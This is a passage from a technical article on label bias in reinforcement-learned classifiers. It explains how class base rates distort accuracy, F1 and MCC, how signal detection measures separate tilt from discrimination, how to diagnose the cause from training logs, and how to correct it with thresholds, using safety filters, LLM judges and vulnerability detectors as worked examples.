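The right mix also depends on how bad each error is. In the readmission experiment, the model trained without balancing was right about 80% of the time by the same reconstruction, and the BD-GRPO model about 78%. If a missed readmission and a false alarm are equally bad, the "collapsed" model was slightly better, and its reluctance to predict readmission isn't label bias. When 22% of patients return, training on equal numbers of patients who do and don't return treats a missed readmission as about 3.5 times as bad as a false alarm. A hospital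 may well want that ratio, but a designer who balances the classes by default has chosen it without considering it.

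## What a skewed benchmark does to the scores

The readmission model trained without balancing had slightly higher accuracy than the BD-GRPO model, but much lower macro-F1. Both scores are correct, but they combine the classifier's errors with the test set's base rate differently, so a benchmark result is hard to interpret without knowing what share of the cases are positive.

Let r be recall, f the false positive rate and π the base rate of the test set. Then:

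accuracy = π × r + (1 − π) × (1 − f)

precision = π × r / [π × r + (1 − π) × f]

F1 = 2 × π × r / [π + π × r + (1 − π) × f]

*Prevalence Threshold and bounds in the Accuracy of Binary Classification Systems* (2021) gives an equivalent formula for F1. If a test set gains positives of the same kind, r and f stay the same, but all three scores change. *Area under the ROC Curve has the Most Consistent Evaluation* (2024) shows that F1, for instance, falls as positives become rarer.

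### One training run on three test sets

In an invented example, reinforcement learning raises a safety filter's recall from 0.80 to 0.95 and its false positive rate from 0.10 to 0.30. The filter now catches more unsafe messages but wrongly flags three times as many safe ones. The three test sets below differ only in their share of unsafe messages.

| Unsafe messages in the test | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Precision before | Precision after | F1 before | F1 after |
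|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.810 | 0.925 | 0.986 | 0.966 | 0.883 | 0.958 |
| 50% | 0.850 | 0.825 | 0.889 | 0.760 | 0.842 | 0.844 |
| 10% | 0.890 | 0.725 | 0.471 | 0.260 | 0.593 | 0.409 |

When 90% of the messages are unsafe, training raises accuracy from 0.81 (0.9 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 0.90) to 0.925 (0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.70), which looks like a clear success. When 10% are unsafe, training lowers accuracy from 0.89 (0.1 × 0.80 + 0.9 × 0.90) to 0.725 (0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.70), which looks like a serious mistake. On the balanced set, accuracy drops a little and F1 hardly changes.

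The change in accuracy is 0.15π − 0.20(1 − π), where π is the share of unsafe messages, because the gain in recall applies only to unsafe messages and the increase in false alarms only to safe ones. Accuracy therefore rises on any test set with more than about 57% unsafe messages. For F1, the break-even point is about 49%. The tilt raises the model's scores on a test set skewed far enough in the same direction and lowers them on one skewed the other way.

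Neither result shows whether the filter got better at telling messages apart. A filter clearly better than the original, with a recall of 0.93 and a false positive rate of 0.12, would also have an accuracy of 0.925 on the 90% test. A filter much worse than the original, with a recall of 0.50 and a false positive rate of 0.25, would also have an accuracy of 0.725 on the 10% test.

### What a constant answer scores

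A classifier that always answers "positive" has a recall of 1 and a precision of π, so its F1 is 2π/(1 + π), or 0.947 on a test with 90% positives. The invented filter scored 0.883 on that test before training, worse than the constant answer, and 0.958 afterwards, barely better. Ferrer argues that any system with a lower F1 than the constant answer is ineffective. That is too strict if the operator cares about both classes, since the filter did distinguish safe from unsafe messages before training.

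When 10% of the examples are positive, a classifier that always answers "positive" has an F1 of 0.18, but one that always answers "negative" has an accuracy of 0.90. The filter's accuracy was lower than 0.90 both before and after training.

Tilting toward "positive" also raises the F1 of a model that has learned nothing. If a share π of the cases are positive and the model flags a share s of all cases at random, its precision is π and its recall is s, so its F1 is 2πs/(π + s). This rises with s and is highest when the model flags every case. *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy, 2014) proved that this holds at any base rate.

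They also proved that, for a model with accurate probabilities, the threshold that maximises F1 is half of the best achievable F1, so it can never be above 0.5. If the best achievable F1 is 0.60, the threshold is 0.30, which is the right threshold only if a miss is about 2.3 times as bad as a false alarm. A developer who picks a training checkpoint by its F1 accepts a ratio like this between the two errors, probably without having chosen it.

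Lu and colleagues tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, on their four-way prosecution benchmark without further training, and it did about as well as a constant answer would. Its micro-F1, which pools the verdicts from all classes before calculating the score, was 0.837, while its macro-F1 was 0.301. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (Opitz, 2024) shows that micro-F1 equals accuracy when every case gets exactly one verdict.

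About 85% of the benchmark's cases ended in prosecution, so always answering "prosecution" would give a micro-F1 of about 0.85 and a macro-F1 of about 0.23. GPT-OSS-20B had a slightly lower micro-F1 than that and only a slightly higher macro-F1. Its F1 was about 0.91 for prosecution but 0.16, 0.11 and 0.02 for the three grounds for dropping a case. The published scores imply that it recommended dropping only about 4% of the cases, roughly a quarter of the number actually dropped.

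The benchmark was skewed in the same direction as the model's tilt, so micro-F1 overstated how well the model performed. Qwen3.6-Max had a lower micro-F1 (0.821), but its macro-F1 of 0.673 was more than twice the other model's. Anyone choosing between the two by micro-F1 would have picked the model that almost never recognised a case with insufficient evidence.

### Measures meant for unequal classes

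Researchers often recommend three other summary scores for unequal classes: balanced accuracy, which is (r + 1 − f)/2 in these symbols, macro-F1 and the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). The MCC is the correlation between verdicts and true labels. It is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0 for random guessing. If s is the share of cases that the classifier flags, Ferrer's derivation gives:

MCC = (r − f) × √[π(1 − π) / (s(1 − s))]

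Here are the three scores for the same invented filter:

| Unsafe messages in the test | Balanced accuracy, before → after | Macro-F1, before → after | MCC, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.850 → 0.825 | 0.685 → 0.805 | 0.473 → 0.611 |
| 50% | 0.850 → 0.825 | 0.850 → 0.822 | 0.704 → 0.671 |
| 10% | 0.850 → 0.825 | 0.765 → 0.615 | 0.559 → 0.405 |

Only balanced accuracy is independent of the base rate. Macro-F1 and MCC, like accuracy, rise sharply on the test with 90% unsafe messages and fall sharply on the one with 10%. Opitz proves that, of the standard measures he examined, only average recall over the classes stays the same when the class mix changes. With two classes, average recall is balanced accuracy.

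A high Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) on a skewed benchmark doesn't carry over to a benchmark with a different mix of labels, so the usual advice about MCC is a little misleading. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) describes MCC as often regarded as particularly informative for unbalanced data, because it avoids the overoptimism of accuracy. It does avoid one kind of overoptimism, since a classifier that always gives the same answer can't get a high MCC.

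A tilt can also raise MCC directly. In one of Ferrer's examples, with equal numbers of positives and negatives, a system that gets a quarter of each class wrong has an MCC of 0.50. A system that gets half of one class wrong and none of the other has the same balanced accuracy but an MCC of 0.58. The first system scores lower because s(1 − s), which is in the denominator of the formula, is largest when the verdicts are evenly split.

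A more practical problem with macro-F1 is that the name refers to two formulas. One averages the F1 scores of the classes, and the other takes the harmonic mean of average precision and average recall. Opitz notes that their results can differ by up to 0.5. He also checked 42 overview papers from recent language-processing competitions and found that only 23.8% gave a formula for their metric.

Balanced accuracy doesn't show which kind of error a classifier makes more often. The trained filter has a balanced accuracy of 0.825, but a filter with a recall of 0.70 and a false positive rate of 0.05 would have the same score while being tilted the other way, toward the negative label. Balanced accuracy also changes when a classifier's threshold moves, so it doesn't measure only how well the classifier separates the two classes.

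The same thing happens with more than two classes. In a competition to label tweets as positive, negative or neutral, one joint winner averaged 68.1% recall, but its recall on the three classes was 87.8%, 51.4% and 65.2%. Opitz points out that the fifth-placed system averaged 66.9%, with at least 64% recall on every class and the highest accuracy of the leading entries.

Balanced accuracy also ignores precision. *The MCC-F1 curve* (2020) gives this as a reason to prefer MCC, which is high only when the classifier does well on all four cells of the confusion matrix. A hypothetical filter with a recall of 0.95 and a false positive rate of 0.05, tested on traffic with 1% unsafe messages, has a balanced accuracy of 0.95, but only 16% of its flags are right. Its MCC is 0.38, which reflects the low precision. An operator who has to review every flag would want a score that does this, so MCC's dependence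 on the base rate is not always a defect.

Recall and the false positive rate, reported separately, show which way a classifier errs and how often. But they don't give precision unless the reader also knows the base rate, and *Bayesian analysis of the prevalence bias* (2021) calls them only a partial perspective for this reason. They also don't rank two classifiers when one has better recall and the other has a lower false positive rate, because that choice depends on how bad someone judges each kind of error to be.

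### Citation judges with similar F1 and opposite tilts

*Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) compared eight language models as judges of citations. The models judged whether each source was relevant to its claim and whether it supported the claim, using 624 claim-source pairs from one long report that contained deliberate errors. The positive class is a citation that passes. According to the human-reviewed reference labels, 79.3% of the citations were relevant but only 18.4% supported their claims.

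On factual support, the judges' F1 scores ranged from 0.649 to 0.750, with overlapping confidence intervals. Two of the judges had similar F1 scores but differed considerably on other measures. Cohen's kappa, shown in the table, measures agreement with the reference labels beyond chance, with 1 meaning perfect agreement.

| Factual support | GPT-5.4-mini | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.671 | 0.649 |
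| Cohen's kappa | 0.580 | 0.590 |
| Supported citations rejected | 18.3% | 47.0% |
| Unsupported citations accepted | about 14% | about 2% |
| Share of all citations passed (true share 18.4%) | about 26% | about 12% |

The last two rows are reconstructions from the published F1 scores and rejection rates, and they match the published kappas. GPT-5.4-mini passes about 44% more citations than it should, and GPT-OSS-120B passes about 37% fewer. F1 and kappa barely differ between the two models, and MCC would be about 0.60 for one and 0.61 for the other. Balanced accuracy differs more (0.84 against 0.75), but it doesn't show that the models are biased in opposite directions, and a difference in threshold might explain the whole gap.

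Leung and colleagues care which way a judge errs because developers use such judges to give rewards in reinforcement learning. A lenient judge would reward a model for citations that don't support its claims, and a strict one would often withhold the reward for good citations. They conclude that judges mostly err by rejecting good citations. That fits GPT-OSS-120B, which made about 54 wrong rejections and 12 wrong acceptances, but not GPT-5.4-mini, which made about 21 wrong rejections and 71 wrong acceptances.

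On relevance, the benchmark's skew went against the judges' tilt. All eight judges were too strict, passing between 42.9% and 72.0% of the citations when 79.3% were relevant. A judge that passed every citation would have an F1 of 0.885, and six of the eight scored below that. Their kappas were still between 0.32 and 0.55, better than the 0 that a constant answer gets.

The study also shows why F1 scores from different benchmarks are hard to compare. GPT-5-mini had almost the same kappa on relevance (0.636) and factual support (0.649), but its F1 scores were 0.908 and 0.710. Much of that gap in F1 could come from the difference in base rates, though kappa depends on the base rate too, so the similar kappas don't prove that the tasks were equally hard for the model. Ferrer says that comparing F-scores across different base rates amounts to comparing two different metrics.

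### Natural or balanced test sets

Lu and colleagues deliberately left the classes of their prosecution benchmark in natural proportions, arguing that test data should have the same class mix as the cases a system will handle in use. This is right for estimating how many errors an operator will see. Their benchmark is a less certain guide to that number because it has the proportions of published decisions, and Chinese authorities publish decisions to drop a case far less often than decisions to prosecute. The proportions among all the cases prosecutors decide may differ a lot.

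They also ran several of the same models on a balanced subset of 100 cases, with 25 for each of the four decisions. When the three grounds for dropping a case are combined into one class, DeepSeek-V4-Pro had an F1 of 0.88 for "prosecute" and 0.51 for "drop" on the full benchmark. On the subset, where three-quarters of the cases were drops, the order reversed, with 0.66 for "prosecute" and 0.85 for "drop". The subset is small and has a different mix of grounds for dropping a case, so the base rate may not explain the whole reversal.

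The argument for balanced sets comes from *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025), which uses judges to compare how often different language models misbehave. If a model breaks the rules in a share x of its answers, a judge reports violations in a share r × x + f × (1 − x), where r is the share of violations it flags and f is the share of acceptable answers it wrongly flags. When two models differ by some amount in x, the judge's reports differ by r − f times that amount. Balanced accuracy is (r − f + 1)/2, so a judge that scores higher on it preserves more of the true difference between models.

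In one case, 8.3% of 1,000 labelled answers broke the rules. Judge A caught 76% of the violations and correctly cleared 85% of the harmless answers, while Judge B caught 57% and cleared 92%. B scored higher on accuracy (0.90 against 0.85), F1 and macro-F1, but A scored higher on balanced accuracy (0.81 against 0.75). A judge that never reported a violation would have had an accuracy of 0.917, higher than both.

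Collot and colleagues call A the better judge, which is reasonable for comparing models. A misses 16 fewer violations than B but raises 64 more false alarms, so it is the better choice for blocking violations in deployment only if a missed violation is more than four times as bad as a false alarm.

They also simulated 100,000 choices among three judges. Choosing by balanced accuracy identified the judge that best ranked the models 75.2% of the time, compared with 70.7% for macro-F1, 67.5% for accuracy and 61.7% for F1. But the simulation drew each judge's recall and false positive rate at random between 0 and 1, so about half the judges were worse than guessing. The difference may be smaller for a developer choosing among competent judges.

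Balanced sets also measure recall more precisely when positives are rare. With 1,000 test cases and 10% positives, a recall of 0.80 has a standard error of 4 percentage points, because it is calculated from only 100 cases. A balanced set of the same size has 500 positives, which reduces the standard error to 1.8 points. Collot and colleagues consider a balanced set ideal but hard to build, since nobody knows the labels before paying people to assign them, and throwing away surplus negatives wastes that money.

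If a benchmark reports recall and the false positive rate separately, readers can see how the classifier treats each class, and an operator can put the two rates into the formulas above with any base rate. For example, suppose the invented filter has a recall of 0.95 and a false positive rate of 0.30 on a balanced test, and the operator expects 2% of messages to be unsafe. The filter would then flag 0.02 × 0.95 + 0.98 × 0.30, or about 31% of all messages. Only about 6% of those flags would be correct, compared with 76% on the balanced test.

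Opitz recommends reporting recall for each class when there are few classes, because precision from one test set can't be carried over to another in this way. He cautions that the projection is idealised, since it assumes the cases within each class are the same in both sets. Benchmark designers often choose difficult negatives, which breaks that assumption. In Li and colleagues' vulnerability tests, every negative was a patched version of a vulnerable function, and the false positive rate on these near-copies may differ considerably from the rate on ordinary code.

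## Detecting the bias and finding its cause

To check for label bias, a developer can run the models from before and after reinforcement learning on the same labelled cases, with the same prompt and sampling temperature. The two confusion matrices show which verdict became more common and whether the extra verdicts are right or wrong. In the previous section's invented example, the filter's recall rose from 0.80 to 0.95 and its false positive rate rose from 0.10 to 0.30. Suppose this filter judges 1,000 messages, of which 100 are unsafe.

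| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe messages flagged | 80 of 100 | 95 of 100 |
| Safe messages flagged | 90 of 900 | 270 of 900 |
| Over-prediction ratio, "unsafe" | 1.70 | 3.65 |
| Over-prediction ratio, "safe" | 0.92 | 0.71 |

The over-prediction ratio depends on the base rate. On a balanced test, the same filter would have a ratio for "unsafe" of 0.90 before training and 1.25 after. A ratio above 1 is therefore weak evidence of a tilt, and a change in the ratio on a fixed set of cases is much better evidence.

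Rare positives make all of these numbers imprecise. If a filter catches 16 of 20 unsafe messages, the 95% confidence interval for its recall runs from about 58% to 92%. A bootstrap gives intervals for the ratios too. It redraws the test cases at random with replacement thousands of times, recalculates the ratio each time and takes the middle 95% of the results. If the bootstrap is used to measure a change between two models, each draw should include both models' verdicts on the same cases.

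Related cases need to stay together when a test set is resampled. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, tested whether language models can tell AI-written German texts from human ones, with AI-written as the positive class. The 103 newspaper segments in one test set came from only 14 articles, so he resampled whole articles, along with everything derived from them.

Some verdicts also change when a developer runs the same model again. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, studied models that judge which of two answers is better. One of them, Solar Decide, changed about one in ten verdicts when it received the same prompt twice. The researchers therefore subtracted the changes that repetition alone produced from those that followed a prompt edit.

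### Separating tilt from discrimination

In the invented example, recall and the false positive rate both rose, so the confusion matrices alone don't show whether the filter learned anything. Signal detection theory, which comes from psychology, separates the two possibilities. It assumes that a classifier reduces each case to an amount of evidence for the positive class and says "positive" when that amount exceeds a threshold. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, apply its two standard measures to language models:

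d′ = z(recall) − z(false positive rate)

c = −½ [z(recall) + z(false positive rate)]

Here z(p) is the point on a standard normal curve with a share p of the area to its left, so z(0.5) is 0. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the average evidence for positive and negative cases, in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages. A positive c means the classifier is biased against flagging.

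| Invented filter | Recall | False positive rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.80 | 0.10 | 2.12 | +0.22 |
| After training | 0.95 | 0.30 | 2.17 | −0.56 |
| After more useful training | 0.93 | 0.12 | 2.65 | −0.15 |

Training tilted the filter toward "unsafe" and barely improved its ability to tell safe messages from unsafe ones. But with 1,000 messages, of which 100 are unsafe, the test measures the change in tilt much more precisely than the change in ability. If we treat the two runs as independent, c, which measures the tilt, changed by −0.78, give or take 0.26, and d′, which measures the ability, changed by +0.05, give or take 0.52.

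The two measures also give the likelihood ratio at the threshold, which under the theory is e^(d′ × c). It falls from about 1.6 before training to 0.30 after, so the trained filter flags some messages that are more than three times as likely to appear among safe messages as among unsafe ones. With equal rewards, training should produce a ratio of 1 if the labels are balanced, or 0.30 if about 77% of them are "unsafe". A developer can compare the measured ratio with the ratio expected from the known rewards and label mix, and look for another cause if they differ.

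Dong and colleagues report two models with nearly equal balanced accuracy but opposite biases. The models had to decide whether a question needed a software tool, with "call the tool" as the positive verdict. Gemma-2-9b had a balanced accuracy of 0.65 and rarely called the tool, while Phi-3.5-mini had 0.64 and called it on most questions.

They also showed that moving the threshold can raise accuracy without any learning. They added a fixed vector to a model's internal activations to make it more likely to act, then trained a copy without the vector to give the same answers. Across four models and six outside benchmarks, c moved toward acting in all 23 combinations of model and benchmark they scored. On the five benchmarks where they could measure it, the models' ability to rank cases stayed the same. Balanced accuracy still rose by up to six points where a model had initially acted too rarely,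 and fell by up to about ten where it had acted too often.

### What signal detection theory assumes

The formulas assume that the evidence follows a normal distribution with the same spread in both classes. If the spreads differ, moving the threshold changes d′ even though the classifier has learned nothing, and a single pair of rates isn't enough to detect this. Laubrock avoids the problem by using a graded score, the difference between the log probabilities of the two answers. He calculates d′ as √2 × z(AUROC), which doesn't depend on the threshold. A generative classifier's share of "unsafe" verdicts over many runs can serve as such a score, unless training has made the runs agree on nearly every case.

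A recall of 1 or a false positive rate of 0 makes z infinite. The usual correction adds half a case to the count of flagged cases and one case to the total, so 20 of 20 becomes 20.5 of 21.

The theory also predicts that telling a model to expect more positives will change c but not d′. Laubrock found that this held approximately when he told models that 80% of the texts were AI-written instead of 20%. Changing the sampling temperature, however, changed both sensitivity and criterion in the three language models that Cacioli (2026) tested over 168,000 trials in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*. Someone comparing two models at different temperatures could therefore mistake a sampling effect for a training effect.

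The criterion c is measured from the midpoint between the positives and negatives in a particular benchmark, so it can change when a designer swaps ordinary negatives for difficult ones. A value of zero is therefore not a universal standard of neutrality. Developers should compare c between models on the same benchmark, and choose a target value based on the base rate and how serious each type of error is.

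Sometimes the problem is d′ itself. After its developers' post-training, Qwen3-8B had a d′ of −1.01 on Laubrock's newspaper texts. This means it tended to rate human texts as more AI-like than AI texts, so no threshold would make it useful.

### Matched pairs

A classifier that always gives the same verdict can score well on a skewed benchmark, but it can't get both functions in a matched pair right. In the VULPO experiments, Li and colleagues sorted pairs of vulnerable and patched functions into four outcomes. The table gives the percentage of answers with each outcome, along with the d′ and c calculated from them.

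| Qwen3-4B after | Both right | Both cleared | Both flagged | Reversed | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 7.5 | 87.6 | 1.2 | 3.8 | 0.29 | 1.51 |
| SFT | 15.0 | 79.7 | 2.4 | 3.0 | 0.67 | 1.28 |
| GRPO, reward for the verdict only | 11.5 | 85.5 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 0.75 | 1.51 |
| VULPO | 22.6 | 65.8 | 5.4 | 6.2 | 0.61 | 0.89 |

If there are many more "both cleared" pairs than "both flagged" pairs, the classifier is tilted toward "safe". The reversed pairs matter because a model guessing at random would get a quarter of the pairs right and reverse another quarter.

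A threshold shift alone could explain why the gap between recall and the false positive rate grew from 12 points after SFT to 16 after VULPO. If the SFT model had kept its d′ and moved its threshold to VULPO's, its gap would in theory be about 18 points. The wider gap is therefore doubtful evidence that VULPO separates the classes better. On this reading, SFT taught the model to tell the classes apart, and both kinds of reinforcement learning mostly moved the threshold, in opposite directions.

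That reading is tentative. The three trained models' d′ values are close enough that chance could explain the differences. Also, a "vulnerable" answer counts as right only if it identifies the correct flaw, so the model isn't making the simple yes-or-no decision the theory describes.

Dong and colleagues built stricter pairs of questions. Both questions in a pair ask whether the same tool would help, but in one situation it helps and in the other it does harm, such as a humidifier in a dry room and in a wet one. A model that answers "yes" to both may be ignoring the situation, or it may distinguish the two but still be too inclined to recommend the tool. Log probabilities distinguish these cases, because the second model gives "yes" a higher score in the dry room than in the wet one.

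Resampling the test set to several base rates can show whether a published lead in F1 depends on the class mix. It adds no new evidence about the model, because it only reweights verdicts already in the confusion matrix.

### Renamed, reordered and empty inputs

A model that appears to have a high or low threshold for acting may instead prefer a particular answer word. Dong and colleagues tested for this by also asking reversed questions, such as "Is using the tool a mistake?", where "no" means act. A preference for "no" makes the threshold look higher under the usual wording and lower under the reversed one. If both measured criteria are expressed in terms of acting, their average therefore estimates the threshold, and half their difference estimates the word preference.

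Of the 16 models tested this way, 12 were still reluctant to act after the correction. In the other four, most of the apparent reluctance was a preference for the word "no". To run the same test on a safety filter, a developer would ask the filter whether a message is unsafe in one run and whether it is safe in another. A filter trained on only one wording may do badly on the other, so the developer should check that d′ doesn't drop much with the other wording before interpreting c.

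The order of the options can matter as much as their names. Laubrock found that OLMo 2, before any fine-tuning, labeled 89% of short chat messages AI-written when the two options were in one order and none when they were reversed. He averaged each text's score over both orders.

Lukassen and colleagues swapped the order of the answers their judges compared. After they subtracted the effect of repetition, the swap changed 37% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's verdicts and at most 6% of the verdicts from each of five 2026 language models. Among models that return a probability for each option without writing any text, the effect reached 24%. Every prompt told the judges to ignore the order, so such an instruction isn't a reliable safeguard.

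Another test, described by Reif and Schwartz (2024) in *Beyond Performance*, replaces the case with an input that has no content ("N/A", a mask symbol or an empty string) and treats the resulting label probabilities as the model's bias. *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* (2026) presents this and several related methods as different estimates of one number, the score above which the classifier should label a case "positive".

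The estimate can be poor. When Reif and Schwartz tested ten models on 279 tasks, correcting for the "N/A" result improved performance little or not at all, and it made label bias considerably worse in models trained to follow instructions. *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning* (2023) proposes replacing "N/A" with random words from the task's own texts, which keeps the typical vocabulary but not the meaning. This worked better in many of Reif and Schwartz's tests, but mostly failed on instruction-trained models with eight or more examples in the prompt.

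Empty inputs are also a poor test of bias in safety filters and vulnerability detectors. An empty message really is safe, so the verdict "safe" is not evidence of bias. A change between checkpoints is more informative, for example if the filter starts calling random words unsafe after reinforcement learning.

Reif and Schwartz prefer to measure bias on real labelled cases. They average the probability the model gives each label within each true class, then average over the classes, so a skewed test set doesn't distort the result. They also measure how much accuracy varies between classes. The two measures can give different results, since a model that gives "yes" an average probability of only 55% may still choose it every time.

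### Watching the training run

Training logs can help narrow down the cause if they separate messages by true class. Otherwise, a rising share of "unsafe" verdicts could mean that the classifier is catching more unsafe messages or that it is wrongly flagging more safe ones. For each class, the developer should record the share of each verdict among the rollouts, the average reward and advantage of each verdict, and the share of unanimous groups. If the trainer discards unanimous groups, the developer should take these measurements before that step.

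| What the logs show | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| The tilt is there before the first update and doesn't grow | The base model or SFT |
| Both verdicts earn the same reward when right, and the model drifts toward the more common training label | The label mix |
| Labels are balanced, but positive verdicts on positive cases earn low or erratic rewards | Unequal difficulty |
| A larger class weight changes the rewards but not the advantages | Standardisation cancels the weight |
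| Nearly all groups in one class are unanimous and right, and errors then begin to appear there | That class has stopped supplying a signal |
| Nearly all groups in one class are unanimous and wrong | The model almost never tries the right verdict |

Adding up the advantages of all rollouts with the verdict "positive", across both classes, shows which way an update is likely to push the model. If the sum is negative, training is making that verdict less likely overall. Several causes can act together, so the table can help in choosing the next experiment but doesn't establish the cause.

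Li and colleagues found that reinforcement learning worked poorly on a model with no SFT, worked best after one to three passes of SFT, and got worse again after more. They suggest that too much SFT makes the rollouts too similar. If so, the logs should show that the share of unanimous groups at the start of reinforcement learning rises with the number of SFT passes.

When a language model assigns the rewards, a person should check a sample of them by class. Li and colleagues checked 400 verdicts from each of three candidate judges. GPT-4.1 mini was wrong on 59, mostly because it accepted answers that named roughly the right type of flaw but explained it badly. GPT-OSS-120B, which they used for training, was wrong on one. A lenient judge like GPT-4.1 mini could give extra reward for "vulnerable" verdicts, and the training log would show only a rising score.

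### Testing the cause

The next step is to run the base model, the SFT model and the reward-trained model on the same cases. Without the SFT model, it is easy to blame the wrong stage. On Laubrock's textbook summaries, OLMo 2's d′ went from −0.12 in the base model to −0.50 after SFT. It was −0.46 after training on preferences between answers and −0.44 after reinforcement learning, so nearly all of the change came from SFT.

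The prompt format must also stay the same. The final OLMo 2 model had a d′ of −0.16 on these summaries with the chat format its developers intended. Comparing that with the base model's −0.12 under a plain prompt would have hidden almost all of the change.

If the tilt appears during reinforcement learning, the developer can start several runs from the same SFT checkpoint and change one thing at a time. A basic design has four runs, one for each combination of equal or class-weighted rewards with natural or balanced labels, all using the same number of cases and updates. If balancing the labels removes the tilt under both rewards, the label mix is the likely cause. If the class weights have no effect, the developer can repeat those runs without standardisation.

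Control runs help show whether the labels themselves matter. Laubrock fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations and added 1,994 judgments of whether news articles were AI-written. In separate conditions, the labels were correct, followed a stereotype about formal writing, or were random. In another condition, the added examples instead answered an unrelated yes-or-no question about the same articles, and in a final one, the model was trained on the conversations alone.

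The correct labels improved the model's answers on newspaper and textbook texts but reversed them on chat messages, so a test on only one kind of text would have been misleading. This experiment used supervised fine-tuning, but the same controls would work for reinforcement learning. A run with random labels would show how far the verdicts drift when the reward contains no information about the cases.

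Laubrock trained each condition three times with different random seeds. Most of the reinforcement learning experiments described earlier report a single run per setting, so some of the differences between settings may be due to chance. Even three runs are few, because if the direction of the tilt were random, all three would tilt the same way one time in four. Five runs would do so one time in sixteen.

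### Prompts and wrong labels

Changing the prompt can create a large tilt without any training. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026) used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to judge whether answers to questions about videos matched reference answers, with "accept" as the positive verdict. They changed only the four worked examples in the model's prompt. The table shows their results on 200 answers from NExT-QA, one of their two benchmarks, with d′ and c calculated from their error counts. Human reviewers accepted 56.5% of these answers.

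| Examples in the prompt | Judge's acceptance rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 accepted, 3 rejected | 58.0% | 0.93 | −0.16 |
| 2 accepted, 2 rejected (first set) | 55.5% | 0.43 | −0.11 |
| 2 accepted, 2 rejected (second set) | 55.0% | 0.78 | −0.08 |
| 3 accepted, 1 rejected | 86.0% | 0.84 | −1.12 |

When the examples were skewed toward acceptance, the judge's acceptance rate was 29.5 points above the human rate, with 66 wrong acceptances and 7 wrong rejections. On the other benchmark, MSVD-QA, the gap was 19.5 points. Examples skewed toward rejection did not lower the acceptance rate on either benchmark. The values of c show the same jump, while d′ does not change consistently.

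Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the judge already leans toward acceptance, so examples that favour rejection have to overcome that lean. Their results barely support this, because with balanced examples the judge accepted slightly fewer NExT-QA answers than the reviewers did. They tested only one set of examples for each skew, and the acceptance-heavy set also contained a different mix of question types. The one-sided pattern may not hold for other judges or for a stronger skew toward rejection.

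A jump this large could still mislead anyone measuring the effect of training. If the prompt contains examples, the developer should use the same ones for every checkpoint and repeat the test with several sets. In Ahmad and colleagues' single-example tests, the acceptance rate on NExT-QA ranged from 53% to 71% depending on which example they drew.

Wrong test labels can also look like label bias. Suppose a test has 100 messages labelled unsafe and 900 labelled safe, but 45 of the "safe" ones are really unsafe. A perfect filter would flag 145 messages, so its measured false positive rate would be 5% and its over-prediction ratio would be 1.45. Wrong labels on 5% of the common class are enough to do this because that class is nine times as large as the other.

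Human judgments can contain such errors. Ahmad and colleagues' two reviewers disagreed on 30 of the 200 NExT-QA answers, and a language model broke the ties in favor of the more lenient reviewer. A stricter tie-break could have lowered the human acceptance rate by up to 15 points. That would change how lenient the judge appears under every prompt, but not the jump between prompts.

Wrong test labels can't change a model's verdicts during training, but they can make a good change look bad. To check, reviewers who can't see the verdicts or the original labels can relabel the cases where the model's verdict changed. They should also relabel a random sample of the cases where it stayed the same, since both versions of the model may have learned the same labelling mistake.

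## Correcting the bias with thresholds, base rates and confidence rewards

If a filter flags too many messages but still scores unsafe ones above safe ones, the operator can fix this by raising the threshold, without retraining the model. But a generative classifier outputs only a verdict, so the operator first has to get a score from it.

### Getting a score

An operator who can see the model's token probabilities can use the probability of the verdict itself. Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning's Razor*, stopped the output just before the verdict, read the probabilities of "Safe" and "Unsafe" as the next word, and rescaled the two to add up to 1. In one model they checked, the two words together averaged more than 99% of the probability, so the rescaling changed little.

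An operator who sees only the model's text output can ask the model to state its confidence as a number, or run it several times and count the share of "unsafe" verdicts, as Yang and colleagues did with their 16 critiques. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, sampled several lines of reasoning about the same content and averaged the verdict's token probability over them.

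The choice of score matters most when the operator can tolerate few false alarms. Chegini and colleagues compared two of these scores for QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, on nine safety tests, with unsafe text as the positive class. They set each threshold so that the false positive rate was at most 1%.

| Recall at a 1% false positive rate | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the verdict token | 30.6% | 16.8% |
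| Stated confidence | 10.0% | 15.5% |

The two scores ranked the texts similarly, with a rank correlation above 0.8. Chegini and colleagues suspect that stated confidence takes too few distinct values for the operator to set a strict threshold. The share of "unsafe" verdicts across repeated runs has the same weakness, because 16 runs can give only 17 different shares. If 3% of safe messages get "unsafe" in all 16 runs, raising the threshold can't bring the false positive rate down to 1% unless the filter stops flagging messages altogether.

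### Choosing the threshold

To hold the false positive rate at 1%, the operator scores a set of messages known to be safe and sets the threshold so that about 1% of them score above it. With 1,000 safe messages, the threshold is roughly the tenth-highest score. The true rate is usually between about 0.5% and 1.7%, because only a few messages determine the threshold.

This method needs no unsafe examples, which helps when they are rare. *ConformalGuard* (2026) uses it for phishing detection. Each new message gets a p-value, roughly the share of known legitimate messages that score at least as high. The system clears any message with a p-value above 0.10. The limit on false alarms holds only if new legitimate messages resemble the ones in the calibration set.

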